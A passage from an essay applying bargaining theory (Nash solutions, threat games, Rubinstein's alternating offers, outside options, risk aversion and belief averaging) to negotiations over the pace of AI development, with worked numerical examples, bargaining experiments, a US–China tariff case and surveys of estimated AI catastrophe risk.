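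The case for expecting a race is stronger for the United States and China, since neither can easily inspect the other's laboratories and both would worry about coming second. But three of the four models that end in a race between states assume one from the start, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A leader that expected a 90% chance of victory and thought catastrophe was much worse than defeat might slow down on its own. The two countries might also keep competing about as hard as they do now if talks failed.

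None of the models includes citizens. People who want a slower pace can vote, protest or sign letters, but development doesn't stop when they withhold their consent. Their fallback is whatever companies and governments would do without them, which for now is the current course. The polls suggest that many people would prefer the fallback to be a pause.

Parties who are unsure what would follow failed talks can average their utilities for the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, because von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are designed for gambles. In the running example, suppose both parties think failure is equally likely to lead to the current course of 0.8 or the mutual race. The disagreement point is then (−0.71, 0.73), and the agreed pace is about 0.75. If they instead give a pause a 10% chance, the current course 50% and the race 40%, the agreed pace is about 0.70.

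The models differ on what would happen without an agreement, and the parties may too. If the cautious party is sure there would be a race and the eager party is sure the current course would continue, they agree on a pace of about 0.95. This is faster than the current course, but the cautious party accepts it because she expects a race otherwise. If their expectations are swapped, the agreed pace is about 0.55.

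## Can a party shift the disagreement point in its favour?

So far the parties have taken the disagreement point as given. But the agreed pace depends heavily on it, so each party has a reason to change it before the talks begin. For example, a government can order its laboratories to prepare for a race, and a company can announce that it will ignore any rule it hasn't signed.

### Choosing threats before the talks

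In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash let the parties choose the disagreement point. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes the process in two stages. Each party first announces a binding threat, which is what it will do if the talks fail, and the two threats set the disagreement point. The parties then make simultaneous demands. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both carry out their threats.

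Many pairs of demands are stable in such a game. If failure meant a pause, for example, any pace from 0.2 to 0.4 could be the outcome, because once each party expects the other to insist on it, neither gains by asking for something else. Nash narrowed the range of outcomes by assuming that the parties are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Asking for a little more then brings a small risk of losing the whole agreement. As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution for the disagreement point the threats created.

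Suppose that in the running example each party can threaten to race or to hold, which means keeping to the current course of 0.8. The cautious party might be a government that dislikes fast development but has laboratories capable of it. If either party races, the pace goes to full speed, and a party that races alone suffers less of the added danger than the one that holds back. With the same invented losses as before, the four possible disagreement points (cautious party's utility first) and the resulting paces are:

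| | Cautious party threatens to hold | Cautious party threatens to race |
|---|---|---|
| **Eager party threatens to hold** | (−0.32, 0.96), agreed pace 0.80 | (−0.8, 0.2), agreed pace 0.61 |
| **Eager party threatens to race** | (−1.4, 0.8), agreed pace 0.87 | (−1.1, 0.5), agreed pace 0.73 |

If the cautious party only threatens to hold, the eager party would get 0.96 from failed talks by holding and 0.8 by racing, so carrying out a threat to race would hurt him. But making the threat raises the agreed pace from 0.80 to 0.87, which he prefers. If she threatens to race, his own threat to race raises the agreed pace from 0.61 to 0.73. He therefore does better by threatening to race whatever she does, and the same is true of her. Both make the threat and agree on a pace of 0.73, so neither carries it out.

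Nash proved that every equilibrium of his threat game leads to the same agreement. The parties' interests are directly opposed at the threat stage, because any pace they might agree on lies between their two favourites. By threatening to race, the eager party can guarantee a pace of at least 0.73, and the cautious party can guarantee a pace of at most 0.73, so they agree on 0.73. This gives the cautious party a payoff of 0.93, slightly less than the 0.96 he would get if neither could make threats, so he would support a ban on threats and the eager party would oppose one.

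A threat that would hurt the party making it can still move the agreed pace in that party's favour if it would hurt the other party more, with each loss measured as the change in pace that would be equally bad. At the current course, an increase of 0.01 in pace lowers the cautious party's payoff by about 0.012 and raises the eager party's by about 0.004. If the eager party raced alone, he would lose 0.16, which at that rate is as bad for him as a slowdown of 0.4. The cautious party would lose 1.08, which is as bad for her as a speed-up of 0.9. Her loss is larger in these terms, so his threat moves the pace his way. If she raced alone, her loss would be equivalent to a speed-up of 0.4 and his to a slowdown of 1.9, so her threat moves the pace her way.

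This is a prediction about rational bargainers. Binmore and colleagues note that such theory offers little guidance on which agreement would be just, and whether a party should gain from making a threat is a moral question.

### Would anyone carry out a threat to race?

Nash's result depends on the threats being binding. If they aren't, the other party can ignore them unless the person making them would want to carry them out. Thomas Schelling doubted that people can often bind themselves to positions in advance. Game theorists therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of plans in which nobody relies on a threat they would rather abandon when the time came.

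Suppose the talks in the example have failed and no threat was binding. If the eager party expects the cautious party to hold, he gets 0.96 by holding and 0.8 by racing, so he holds. If he expects her to race, he gets 0.5 by racing and 0.2 by holding, so he races. She also prefers to match him. If he holds, she gets −0.32 by holding and −0.8 by racing, and if he races, she gets −1.1 by racing and −1.4 by holding.

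A threat to race alone is therefore a bluff, but a mutual race is possible if each party expects the other to start. If both expect restraint, the disagreement point is the current course and the pace stays at 0.80. If both expect a race, they agree on a pace of 0.73. An announcement changes the pace only if the parties believe it and change their expectations. A threat to race is more believable if the payoffs resemble those in the model of strategic preemption, where each state would want to deploy first whatever its rival said.

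A party could try to make its threat binding, for instance by passing a law that lifts all limits on development if the talks fail, but the talks might then fail. If the cautious party only threatens to hold, the eager party's binding threat exchanges a certain 0.96 for about 0.98 if there is a deal and 0.8 if there isn't, so it is worth making only if the chance of failure is below about 13%. If instead the eager party only threatens to hold, the limit for the cautious party's binding threat is about 29%. Binmore and colleagues describe a model by Vincent Crawford in which a party making a demand is uncertain how much it would lose by backing down. Talks can then end in impasse, and increasing that loss doesn't necessarily make impasse less likely.

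Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, extend Nash's analysis from a single encounter to repeated games with contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there. Governments and large AI companies do deal with each other repeatedly, but that won't make their threats much easier to enforce if they think the next race will be the last one.

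Advanced AI systems might also be able to make commitments that people can't. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni gives diplomacy between national AGI projects as one example of what such systems might bargain over. Each agent can first commit to limits on how it will bargain, then credibly reports its demands and what it will do if the talks fail. One agent might commit to accepting no less than half and fighting if the other refuses. The other might avoid learning about such commitments until it can make its own, so that nobody gains by trying to influence it. The agents may predict each other wrongly and lock in incompatible demands, in which case each does what it said it would do if the talks failed. A government that let an AI system bind it in this way would make its threat to race more believable, but it would also be more likely to have to carry out that threat.

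### What happens while the parties talk

Nash's demand game has only one round, but talks about AI could last for years, and development will either continue at some pace or be paused in the meantime. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein modelled bargaining over time. The parties alternate offers, as in the model that Osborne describes, but each refusal causes a delay instead of a chance of collapse. They can make any number of offers, and past offers are not binding. The only pressure to agree is that both parties would rather have a given deal sooner.

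Suppose that two people are dividing a dollar, and that money one round from now is worth a fraction δ of the same money today. Let m be the share that whoever makes the offer can expect to keep. A person who refuses will make the next offer and keep m, but a round later, so refusing is worth δm. The proposer has to offer that much and keeps the rest. This gives

m = 1 − δm, so m = 1/(1 + δ).

If the discount factor δ is 0.9, the proposer keeps about 53 cents of a dollar and the other accepts 47 cents at once. Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame-perfect outcome. As the delay between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and the split depends on relative patience. If one person discounts the future at 5% a year and the other at 10%, the more patient one gets two thirds.

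Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared this model with the version that has a chance of collapse. When the pressure to agree is very small in each round, both models lead to a Nash solution, but with different disagreement points. If the risk of collapse presses the parties to agree, the disagreement point is what they get after a collapse, as Osborne concludes. If the pressure comes from delay, it is what they receive while they are still talking. For example, in wage talks held during a strike, it is the income of the workers and the firm during the strike.

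When both pressures are present, the disagreement point is a mixture. The 1989 survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein has a formula for this, which we can adapt to a bargain over pace. If both parties discount the future at a rate r per year and the talks collapse at a rate λ per year, each party's disagreement utility is

(r × utility while talking + λ × utility after collapse) / (r + λ).

### Talks under a moratorium and talks without one

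Suppose the cautious and eager parties agree to stop frontier development while they talk. If the talks collapsed, development would return to the current course of 0.8. Both parties discount the future at 5% a year.

| Rate of collapse per year | Disagreement point (cautious, eager) | Agreed pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.26 |
| 1% | (−0.05, 0.16) | 0.33 |
| 5% | (−0.16, 0.48) | 0.47 |
| 20% | (−0.26, 0.77) | 0.63 |

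If development instead continues at 0.8 while they talk, the agreed pace is 0.80 in every row, because the eager party already has what he would get without an agreement and can talk for as long as the other party likes. The parties' preferences and the outcome if talks collapse are the same in both cases, so changing only what happens to development during the talks can move the result from 0.80 to 0.26.

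When the parties argue over the procedure for talks, they are therefore also arguing over pace. The cautious party should ask for a halt before negotiations start, and the eager party should insist on negotiating while development continues. Campaigners who ask for a pause to give governments time to negotiate are, in effect, also asking for a different disagreement point.

A moratorium also puts more pressure on the less patient party. If the talks can't collapse and the eager party discounts the future twice as fast as the cautious one, the agreed pace falls from 0.26 to 0.24. Some of the people with the most to gain from speed, such as the frail patients in Bostrom's argument, have good reason to be impatient because they may die before the talks end.

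### Walking out

A party may also leave the talks for good and take its outside option. In Rubinstein's model, an outside option matters only if it is worth more to that party than the agreement it would otherwise reach, because a threat to leave for something worse isn't credible. If one party's option is better than the agreement, that party gets the value of its option and the other gets what remains. If both parties' options are better, they don't agree.

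Suppose two governments halt development while they talk, and both race if either walks out. As before, the race is worth −1.1 to the cautious government and 0.5 to the eager one. If neither could leave, they would agree on a pace of 0.26, which is worth about 0.45 to the eager government. Since the eager government would get slightly more from the race, the cautious one has to offer a pace of about 0.29, which is worth 0.5 to the eager one. If the race were worth only 0.4 to the eager government, the pace would stay at 0.26.

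The same mutual race leads to a pace of 0.73 when it is the disagreement point. The results differ because an outside option sets a minimum on what one party will accept, but neither party experiences it during the talks. A negotiator who hears "we can always walk out and race" should therefore ask whether the other side would be better off racing than signing the proposed agreement.

This result depends on the rules of the talks. It assumes that a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve the terms. Avner Shaked studied talks in which a party can leave after the other side refuses its offer, as in a quick deal by telephone. Such talks have several equilibria, and in some of them the other side believes the threat that an offer is final. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein also find it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached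 strikingly different conclusions about outside options with a somewhat different model.

### Do real bargainers behave like this?

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the idea that an outside option matters only if a bargainer would take it. This idea predicted the deals better than the common practice of treating outside options as the disagreement point.

A later experiment by Eythan Weg and Rami Zwick was less favourable. *Gaming with Fairness*, by Zwick and Mak, describes how pairs of people took turns making offers to divide $20. Each round of delay cost one person $2.00 and the other $0.10, so in theory the person with the low cost should get almost everything. In some games either person could also quit, which left both with nothing and still owing their delay costs. Quitting was worthless, so the option should have made no difference.

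The option to quit made a large difference. Each first mover played that role three times. By the third time, when the low-cost player moved first, that player got at least 80% of the money in 59% of games without the option and in none with it. When the high-cost player moved first, the figures were 28% and 11%. The boldest quarter of low-cost first movers opened by demanding $18 or more without the option, but only $14 or more with it. People quit in 4 of 108 games. The threat of quitting held demands down even though nobody would rationally carry it out, perhaps because low-cost players worried that an insulted partner would quit anyway. A cautious government's right to leave the talks might likewise have more influence than the theory suggests.

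Tests of Rubinstein's model have had mixed results. In one experiment that Zwick and Mak report, pairs divided 60 Israeli shekels, and the money shrank with delay at a rate set for each person. In theory, the first mover should have received 91% when she was the more patient person, 60% when the two were equally patient, and 18% when she was less patient. The average final offers were in the opposite order. Replacing the shrinking money with a chance of breakdown gave similar results. But when delay cost each person a fixed sum per round, the results strongly supported the theory, even though it predicts very unequal deals.

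People also tend to underuse a strong disagreement point. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had participants earn their disagreement payoffs by doing a repetitive task, then bargain over a sum of money. In theory, each extra dollar in one person's disagreement payoff should raise that person's share by 50 cents and lower the other's by 50 cents. The actual effects were mostly smaller, and matched the theory only when people could exchange offers freely and one person's disagreement payoff was more than half the sum, so that an equal split would have given that person less than not agreeing.

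Anbarci and Feltovich's results suggest that equal splits discourage people from pressing an advantage. A bargain over the pace of AI development has no obvious equal split, but negotiators might still be drawn to the midpoint between two opening positions. A party that worked hard to improve its disagreement point might then gain less than the 0.87 or 0.61 in the threat example would suggest.

### Tariffs as bargaining chips

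In Nash's model, nobody has to carry out a threat, because the parties always agree. In practice, a party may have to make things worse before it negotiates. Hu, Mei and Ni (2025), in *Tariffs as Bargaining Chips*, estimate whether doing so could leave a country better off in the trade war between the United States and China. In 2022, Katherine Tai, the US Trade Representative, defended keeping the tariffs by saying that "a trade negotiator never walks away from leverage".

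The authors used a model of trade between ten major economies and the rest of the world to simulate two negotiations. In one, the United States and China bargain with their 2017 tariffs as the disagreement point. In the other, they first impose the tariffs of 2018 and 2019, then bargain with these higher tariffs as the disagreement point. The increases raised the average US rate on Chinese goods from about 3% to 13% and the average Chinese rate on US goods from about 7% to 15%. The authors estimated the countries' bargaining weights from the terms on which China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, which gave the United States a weight between 0.58 and 0.84 out of 1.

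| Change in welfare since 2017 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Trade war, without a deal | −0.005% | −0.048% |
| Direct talks | +0.011% to +0.016% | +0.003% to +0.008% |
| Trade war, then talks | +0.032% to +0.045% | −0.034% to −0.016% |

The trade war hurts both countries, but it hurts China almost ten times as much in percentage terms. It also lets the United States offer much larger tariff cuts in negotiations. In 2017 US tariffs were already so low that cutting them to zero could win little in return. By negotiating after the trade war, the United States ends up with about three times the gain it would have had from direct talks.

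The result depends on several assumptions. If China had retaliated in the way that was best for itself, the United States would have needed a bargaining weight above 0.55, rather than 0.1, to gain from the trade war. The estimate of that weight is also uncertain. When Hu and colleagues assumed that the two countries had bargained over both sets of tariffs at once in 2001, they estimated a US weight of 0.08, which is too low for the United States to gain from the trade war. They reject this figure because it conflicts with the common view that the United States had the stronger position.

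A country is also harmed by the trade war before it gets the benefits of a deal. In a two-period version of the model, the United States gains only if it values the second period at more than 81% of the first. The negotiation is also simulated. In reality the tariffs stayed in place throughout Joe Biden's presidency, so both countries were harmed for years.

An AI developer could try the same approach by speeding up before the talks so that it has more to concede. This works only if the speed-up hurts the other party more than it hurts the developer, with each loss measured in units of pace. In the variant of the example where competition has pushed the eager party to a pace of 0.8, although he would prefer 0.6 for everyone, the parties agree on about 0.55. If he sped up to 0.9 before negotiating, he would move further from his own preferred pace, and the agreed pace would fall to about 0.53.

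## Does fear of catastrophe strengthen or weaken a party's position?

A threat to race moves the agreed pace only if the other party would suffer from a race, so we might expect a party that fears an AI catastrophe to get a bad deal. The best-known result about fear and bargaining supports this, but it assumes that the agreement carries no risk.

### Dividing something certain

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981) showed that when two people each bargain with the same opponent over outcomes that involve no risk, such as shares of a sum of money, the more risk-averse person gets less under both Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. One person is more risk-averse than another if she turns down every gamble he would turn down and some he would take. Rausser and Simon (2016) restate the theorem in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*.

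Suppose a woman and a man are dividing $100 and get nothing if they disagree. If both have utility proportional to money, they get $50 each. But suppose her utility is the square root of what she receives, so that she is indifferent between $25 for certain and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. If she gets x dollars, the Nash product is √x × (100 − x), which is largest when x is about 33. At an even split, an extra dollar would raise her utility by about 1% and lower his by 2%, so moving money to him increases the Nash product until the two percentages are equal.

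In *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, Volij and Winter (2002) find it puzzling that a more risk-averse bargainer gets a smaller share in Nash's model, because nobody faces any risk when two people divide money. Alvin Roth's explanation is that neither bargainer knows what the other will do, so each sees some chance that the talks will fail. This fits Zeuthen's account, in which the party less willing to risk a collapse concedes next, but Nash's model doesn't include that chance. Volij and Winter also show that the result depends on the theory of risk used. In expected utility theory, one curve describes both a person's dislike of gambles and how quickly extra money loses its value to her. Under Menahem Yaari's theory, which separates the two, making one risk-averse bargainer even more risk-averse doesn't change the division.

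Rausser and Simon argue that a bargainer gets less if she is averse to gambles that could end in breakdown or in something nearly as bad, but not if she is averse only to gambles among good outcomes. Suppose another woman's utility is proportional to money up to $50, and she has no use for more. Unlike the woman in the first example, she would keep $50 rather than take a 99% chance of $100. Yet the Nash solution gives her $50, because she is more willing to gamble when the certain amount is small.

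### When the agreement is a gamble

Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied agreements that might leave a party worse off than no deal. A more risk-averse party needs better terms before she will sign such an agreement, so her fear can strengthen her position.

For example, suppose filling a dangerous job is worth $20,000 to an employer, and the worker has a 10% chance of an accident that would cost her $30,000. If she is risk-neutral, she will take the job for anything above $3,000, and the Nash solution is a wage halfway between $3,000 and $20,000, or $11,500. If she gives losses three times as much weight as gains, the lowest wage she will accept is $7,500 and the Nash wage is $13,750. If the job were safe, both kinds of worker would get $10,000.

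*Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, by Li, Sun and colleagues, separates two effects of a party's risk aversion. A more risk-averse party is more afraid of failing to agree, which weakens her position and helps her opponent. Her risk aversion also changes how much the parties can jointly gain from agreeing. In the paper's example with normally distributed payoffs, the joint gain grows if disagreement is riskier for her than her share of the agreement, and shrinks if her share is riskier. Her opponent ends up worse off only if the gain shrinks by enough to outweigh the benefit of her weaker position. Zilcha, Zhou and Safra (1990), in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Risky Outcomes*, had already considered bargains in which disagreement is risky as well as agreement.

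An agreement to develop AI at any pace above zero may end in a catastrophe that leaves everyone much worse off than a pause would. Failing to agree is risky too, because even if it led to a pause, the other dangers that Bostrom lists would remain. If failed talks lead to a race instead, disagreement may be riskier than agreement.

### Fear of speed and fear of breakdown

Suppose the cautious party in the running example gives the dangers a third more weight. Her gain over a pause falls from 0.4x − x² to 0.4x − 1.33x². Dividing by 1.33, which changes only the unit of her utility, gives 0.3x − x².

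If disagreement means a pause, the Nash pace is the smaller root of

4x² − 6.9x + 1.2 = 0,

which is about 0.20, compared with 0.26 before. The fastest pace she will accept falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Fear has strengthened her position, like that of the worker with the dangerous job.

If disagreement means a mutual race, she now gets 0.3 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.2 from it, compared with −1.1 before. The extra loss from racing is still 0.5 on her new scale because she also gives the added danger of racing a third more weight. The Nash product is

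(0.3x − x² + 1.2)(2x − x² − 0.5),

and setting its slope to zero gives

4x³ − 6.9x² − 0.2x + 2.25 = 0.

The root between 0 and 1 is about 0.726, compared with 0.733 before, so her extra fear has hardly changed the pace.

Fearing speed more has two effects that nearly cancel out. If the race were still worth −1.1 to her, her dislike of speed would lower the agreed pace to about 0.711. But because a race is fast and dangerous, her fear also gives her more to lose if talks break down, and this brings the pace back up to 0.726. Even if she saw no benefit in AI at any pace, so that her gain was just −x², the agreed pace would be about 0.71. If the fallback were a pause instead of a race, she would then veto all development.

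Fear of a race, by itself, makes the agreed pace faster. If she doubled the weight she gives to the added danger of racing, raising her extra loss from 0.5 to 1, the parties would agree on a pace of about 0.78. She would then fear both speed and racing more than in the original example, but would end up with a faster pace.

When a race is the fallback, the eager party's fear matters much more. If he gives the dangers a third more weight, his gain from a pace of x becomes 1.5x − x². He then prefers a pace of 0.75, and a mutual race is worth 0 to him instead of 0.5.

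| Agreed pace if disagreement means | Pause | Current course of 0.8 | Mutual race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.260 | 0.800 | 0.733 |
| Cautious party gives dangers a third more weight | 0.196 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Eager party gives dangers a third more weight | 0.257 | 0.734 | 0.561 |

If the parties would pause development without an agreement, a campaigner who wants a slower pace should therefore focus on people who are already cautious. If they would instead continue on the current course or race, persuading the eager party that the dangers are serious is much more effective.

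Parties may also misrepresent their fears. In a strategic model where bargainers are unsure of each other's preferences, Osborne finds that someone may want to seem more risk-averse than he is. The cautious party has this incentive if failure to agree leads to a pause. If she convinced the eager party that her gain was 0.3x − x² when it was really 0.4x − x², they would agree on 0.20, almost exactly her favourite pace. If failure to agree leads to a race, she would want to exaggerate her fear of speed and hide her fear of racing, which is hard to do convincingly when both fears are about the same catastrophe.

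### How likely do people think a catastrophe is?

A party may give danger a lot of weight because she would mind a catastrophe more or because she thinks it more likely. The running example is compatible with either. Suppose that both parties value the benefits of full speed at 1 and a catastrophe at −10, each on its own scale, and that the chance of catastrophe grows with the square of the pace. If P is the chance at full speed, the gain from a pace x is

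x − 10Px².

This is 2.5 times the cautious party's formula when P is 25%, and half the eager party's when P is 5%. The two parties could therefore have the same values and disagree only about the facts.

Actual estimates of the risk differ at least as much. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, puts the median estimated chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean at 18.3%. About a quarter of the researchers gave at least 25%. Only about 10% of those invited responded, the answers date from December 2024, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

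*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that putting the same question to 241 language models also produced an answer of about 10%. This is weak corroboration, because the models learned from text in which people discuss such estimates.

Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, describes a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which measures the accuracy of predictions. The survey asked about the chance that AI kills at least 10% of the world's population. The median expert put this at 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) put it at 0.1% and 2.4%. These estimates are lower than those in the AI Impacts survey, even though killing a tenth of humanity is a less extreme outcome than extinction. However, the AI Impacts question also covers disempowerment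 without mass death.

| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Portfolio) | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts (Insider.gr) | AI kills at least 10% of people by 2100 | Median 5% |
| Superforecasters (Insider.gr) | AI kills at least 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2.4% |

Estimates of catastrophic risk differ partly because definitions of catastrophe differ. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if policies didn't change. With practical safeguards, that number fell to five. The study counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe.

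Individual estimates go much higher. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's figure assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so it applies to the case where talks about pace fail.

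Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute rejects such numbers, telling Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calls a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but adds that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

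Public opinion is harder to compare because pollsters rarely ask for a probability. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. This figure doesn't measure how much respondents would slow AI development to avoid that outcome.

People who disagree about the size of the risk may still agree that a slower pace would reduce it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, optimists and pessimists both thought so, and estimates of the risk roughly doubled when respondents assumed rapid progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

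### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Parties with different beliefs may both want something only because at least one of them is wrong. Suppose that two governments can sign a treaty that each values at 0.6, on a scale where winning a race is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. Each is 80% sure that it would win, so each expects 0.8 from racing and refuses to sign. But they can't both have an 80% chance of winning. If they agreed on the odds, at least one of them would put its own chance at 50% or less and would prefer the treaty.

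Philosophers and economists call this spurious unanimity. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, compares a similar case to Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's example of two gentlemen who are willing to fight a duel only because each expects to win.

Under Nash's solution, the parties agree on a pace of about 0.95 when the cautious party expects a race if talks fail and the eager party expects the current course to continue. They would agree on a slower pace, 0.73 or 0.80, if they shared either belief. The Pareto efficiency axiom doesn't rule out the faster pace, because each party measures its gains with its own probabilities.

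Philippe Mongin proved, as Brandl explains, that if a society's choices maximise expected utility and follow its members' preferences whenever they are unanimous, the society's preferences must be the same as one member's, unless all the members share the same beliefs or the same utility function. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed a weaker condition, under which society has to respect unanimity only when the members agree on how likely each outcome is under the options they are comparing. Society's utility function is then a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and its beliefs are a weighted combination of the members' beliefs.

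### Averaging beliefs

Brandl's own rule gives everyone equal weight. It averages the members' probabilities and adds up their utilities after rescaling each person's to run from 0 to 1. This rescaling may not be a fair way to compare people, but it doesn't affect the result when the parties have the same values and differ only about the facts.

In the example, the average of the two risk estimates, 25% and 5%, is 15%, so both parties would gain x − 1.5x² if they accepted it. That gain is largest at a pace of one third. The fallback doesn't affect this result, which is a weakness if the average is only a rule that someone else imposes. An eager party who still believes the risk is 5% would rather keep the current course of 0.8 than sign an agreement at one third.

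Averaging the parties' estimates also removes the cautious party's protection. With nine eager people and one cautious person, the average estimate is 7% and the best pace is about 0.71. If failing to agree meant a pause, the cautious person would veto any pace above 0.4.

The implied pace also depends on whether we use the mean or the median. If we treat the AI Impacts estimates as chances of catastrophe at full speed, which is not quite what the survey asked, the mean of 18.3% gives a pace of about 0.27 and the median of 10% gives 0.50. A few very worried respondents can raise a mean much more than a median.

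People could also misreport their beliefs. If the cautious party claimed 45% instead of 25%, the average would rise to 25% and the pace would fall to 0.20, the pace she wants. The eager party would have the same reason to claim that there was no risk.

### Making the pace depend on a test

The parties can make a conditional agreement without settling who is right. They can agree in advance to develop slowly if AI systems fail a stated safety test and quickly if the systems pass.

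Suppose that frontier AI is either dangerous, with a 30% chance of catastrophe at full speed, or safe, with no chance of one. The cautious party puts the chance that it is dangerous at five in six, and the eager party puts it at one in six. Their overall estimates of the chance of catastrophe at full speed are then 25% and 5%, as before. A reliable test will show which kind of AI they have.

If AI is dangerous, the gain from a pace x is x − 3x², and the best pace is about 0.17. If it is safe, the gain is x, and the best pace is full speed. Suppose the parties agree to adopt the best pace for whichever result they get.

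| Expected gain over a pause, on each party's original scale | Cautious party | Eager party |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed fixed pace of 0.26 | 0.036 | 0.45 |
| Party's favourite fixed pace | 0.040 | 1.00 |
| Pace depends on the test | 0.094 | 1.69 |

Each party prefers the conditional agreement to any fixed pace, including its own favourite. The cautious party expects the test to prevent a dangerous mistake, and the eager party expects it to allow full speed. The agreement would even end the deadlock over a current course of 0.8, which is worth 0.96 to the eager party.

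Real tests make mistakes, and the parties will worry about different ones. If a dangerous system has more than about an 8% chance of passing, the cautious party prefers the fixed pace of 0.26, and above about 14% she prefers a pause. The eager party hardly minds such errors, because he thinks the AI is probably safe, but he would object to a test that often failed safe systems. The parties would then disagree about the test rather than the danger, which is still progress if test quality is easier to measure than the risk of catastrophe.

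The parties could also respond to an imperfect test by agreeing to go slower than full speed after a pass. Suppose a dangerous system has a 20% chance of passing. After a pass, the cautious party would still think there was an even chance that the AI was dangerous. She would prefer any pace up to about 0.67 to a pause, but she would prefer a pause to full speed.

A conditional agreement can also work like a bet, appealing to both parties only because they disagree about the odds. Suppose the parties in the original example make the pace depend on an election that has no bearing on AI safety, with a pace of 0.20 if one candidate wins and 0.37 if the other does. If the cautious party is 90% sure of the first result and the eager party is 90% sure of the second, both prefer this to a fixed pace of 0.26. But if they agreed on the candidates' chances, at least one of them would prefer the fixed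 pace, whatever those chances were. By contrast, both parties would sign the agreement based on a reliable safety test whatever estimate of the danger they shared.

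## Does the method avoid comparing people, and is its result fair?

Because of Nash's invariance axiom, nobody has to judge whether the cautious party's gain is larger than the eager party's. But Nash's solution measures each party's gain from the disagreement point, so the choice of that point settles much of what a comparison between the parties would otherwise settle.

At the Nash solution, a small change in pace raises one party's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. The same pace therefore also maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain. When failure means a pause, the cautious party gains 0.036 and the eager party 0.452, so one unit of the cautious party's utility counts for as much as 12.4 units of the eager party's. When failure means a mutual race, the cautious party gains 0.856 and the eager party 0.429, so one unit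 of the cautious party's utility counts for only half a unit of the eager party's.

The figures 12.4 and 0.5 depend on arbitrary units. If we multiplied his utilities by ten, they would become 124 and 5. But in any units, her weight under a pause is about 25 times her weight under a race. So an arbitrator who declines to say how much each person's utility should count still makes that kind of decision by picking the fallback.

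Avoiding comparisons between people also leaves out information that many would think relevant. Suppose the cautious party wants a slow pace because she fears that AI will kill her children, and another woman wants one because she owns shares in a newspaper that AI is driving out of business. If they would make the same choices among gambles on the pace, both have the gain 0.4x − x², and either would reach a pace of 0.26 by bargaining with the eager party. To say that the mother has the stronger claim, we would have to compare the two women's stakes.

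### Other rules that don't depend on scale

Like Nash's solution, the rule in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) does not depend on the units of utility. It gives each party the same fraction of the most that party could gain from any agreement both would accept. The paper showed that a different set of four axioms leads to this rule as the unique solution.

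When failure means a pause, the cautious party could gain at most 0.04. The eager party could gain at most 0.64, at her acceptance limit of 0.4. The Kalai–Smorodinsky pace solves

(0.4x − x²)/0.04 = (2x − x²)/0.64,

which gives x = 4.4/15, or about 0.29. Each party gets 78% of its maximum. At Nash's 0.26, she gets 91% of hers and he gets 71% of his.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a law forbade any pace above 0.3, the eager party's maximum payoff would fall to 0.51 and the rule's pace would drop from 0.293 to 0.264, even though 0.293 would still be legal. Nash's pace wouldn't change.

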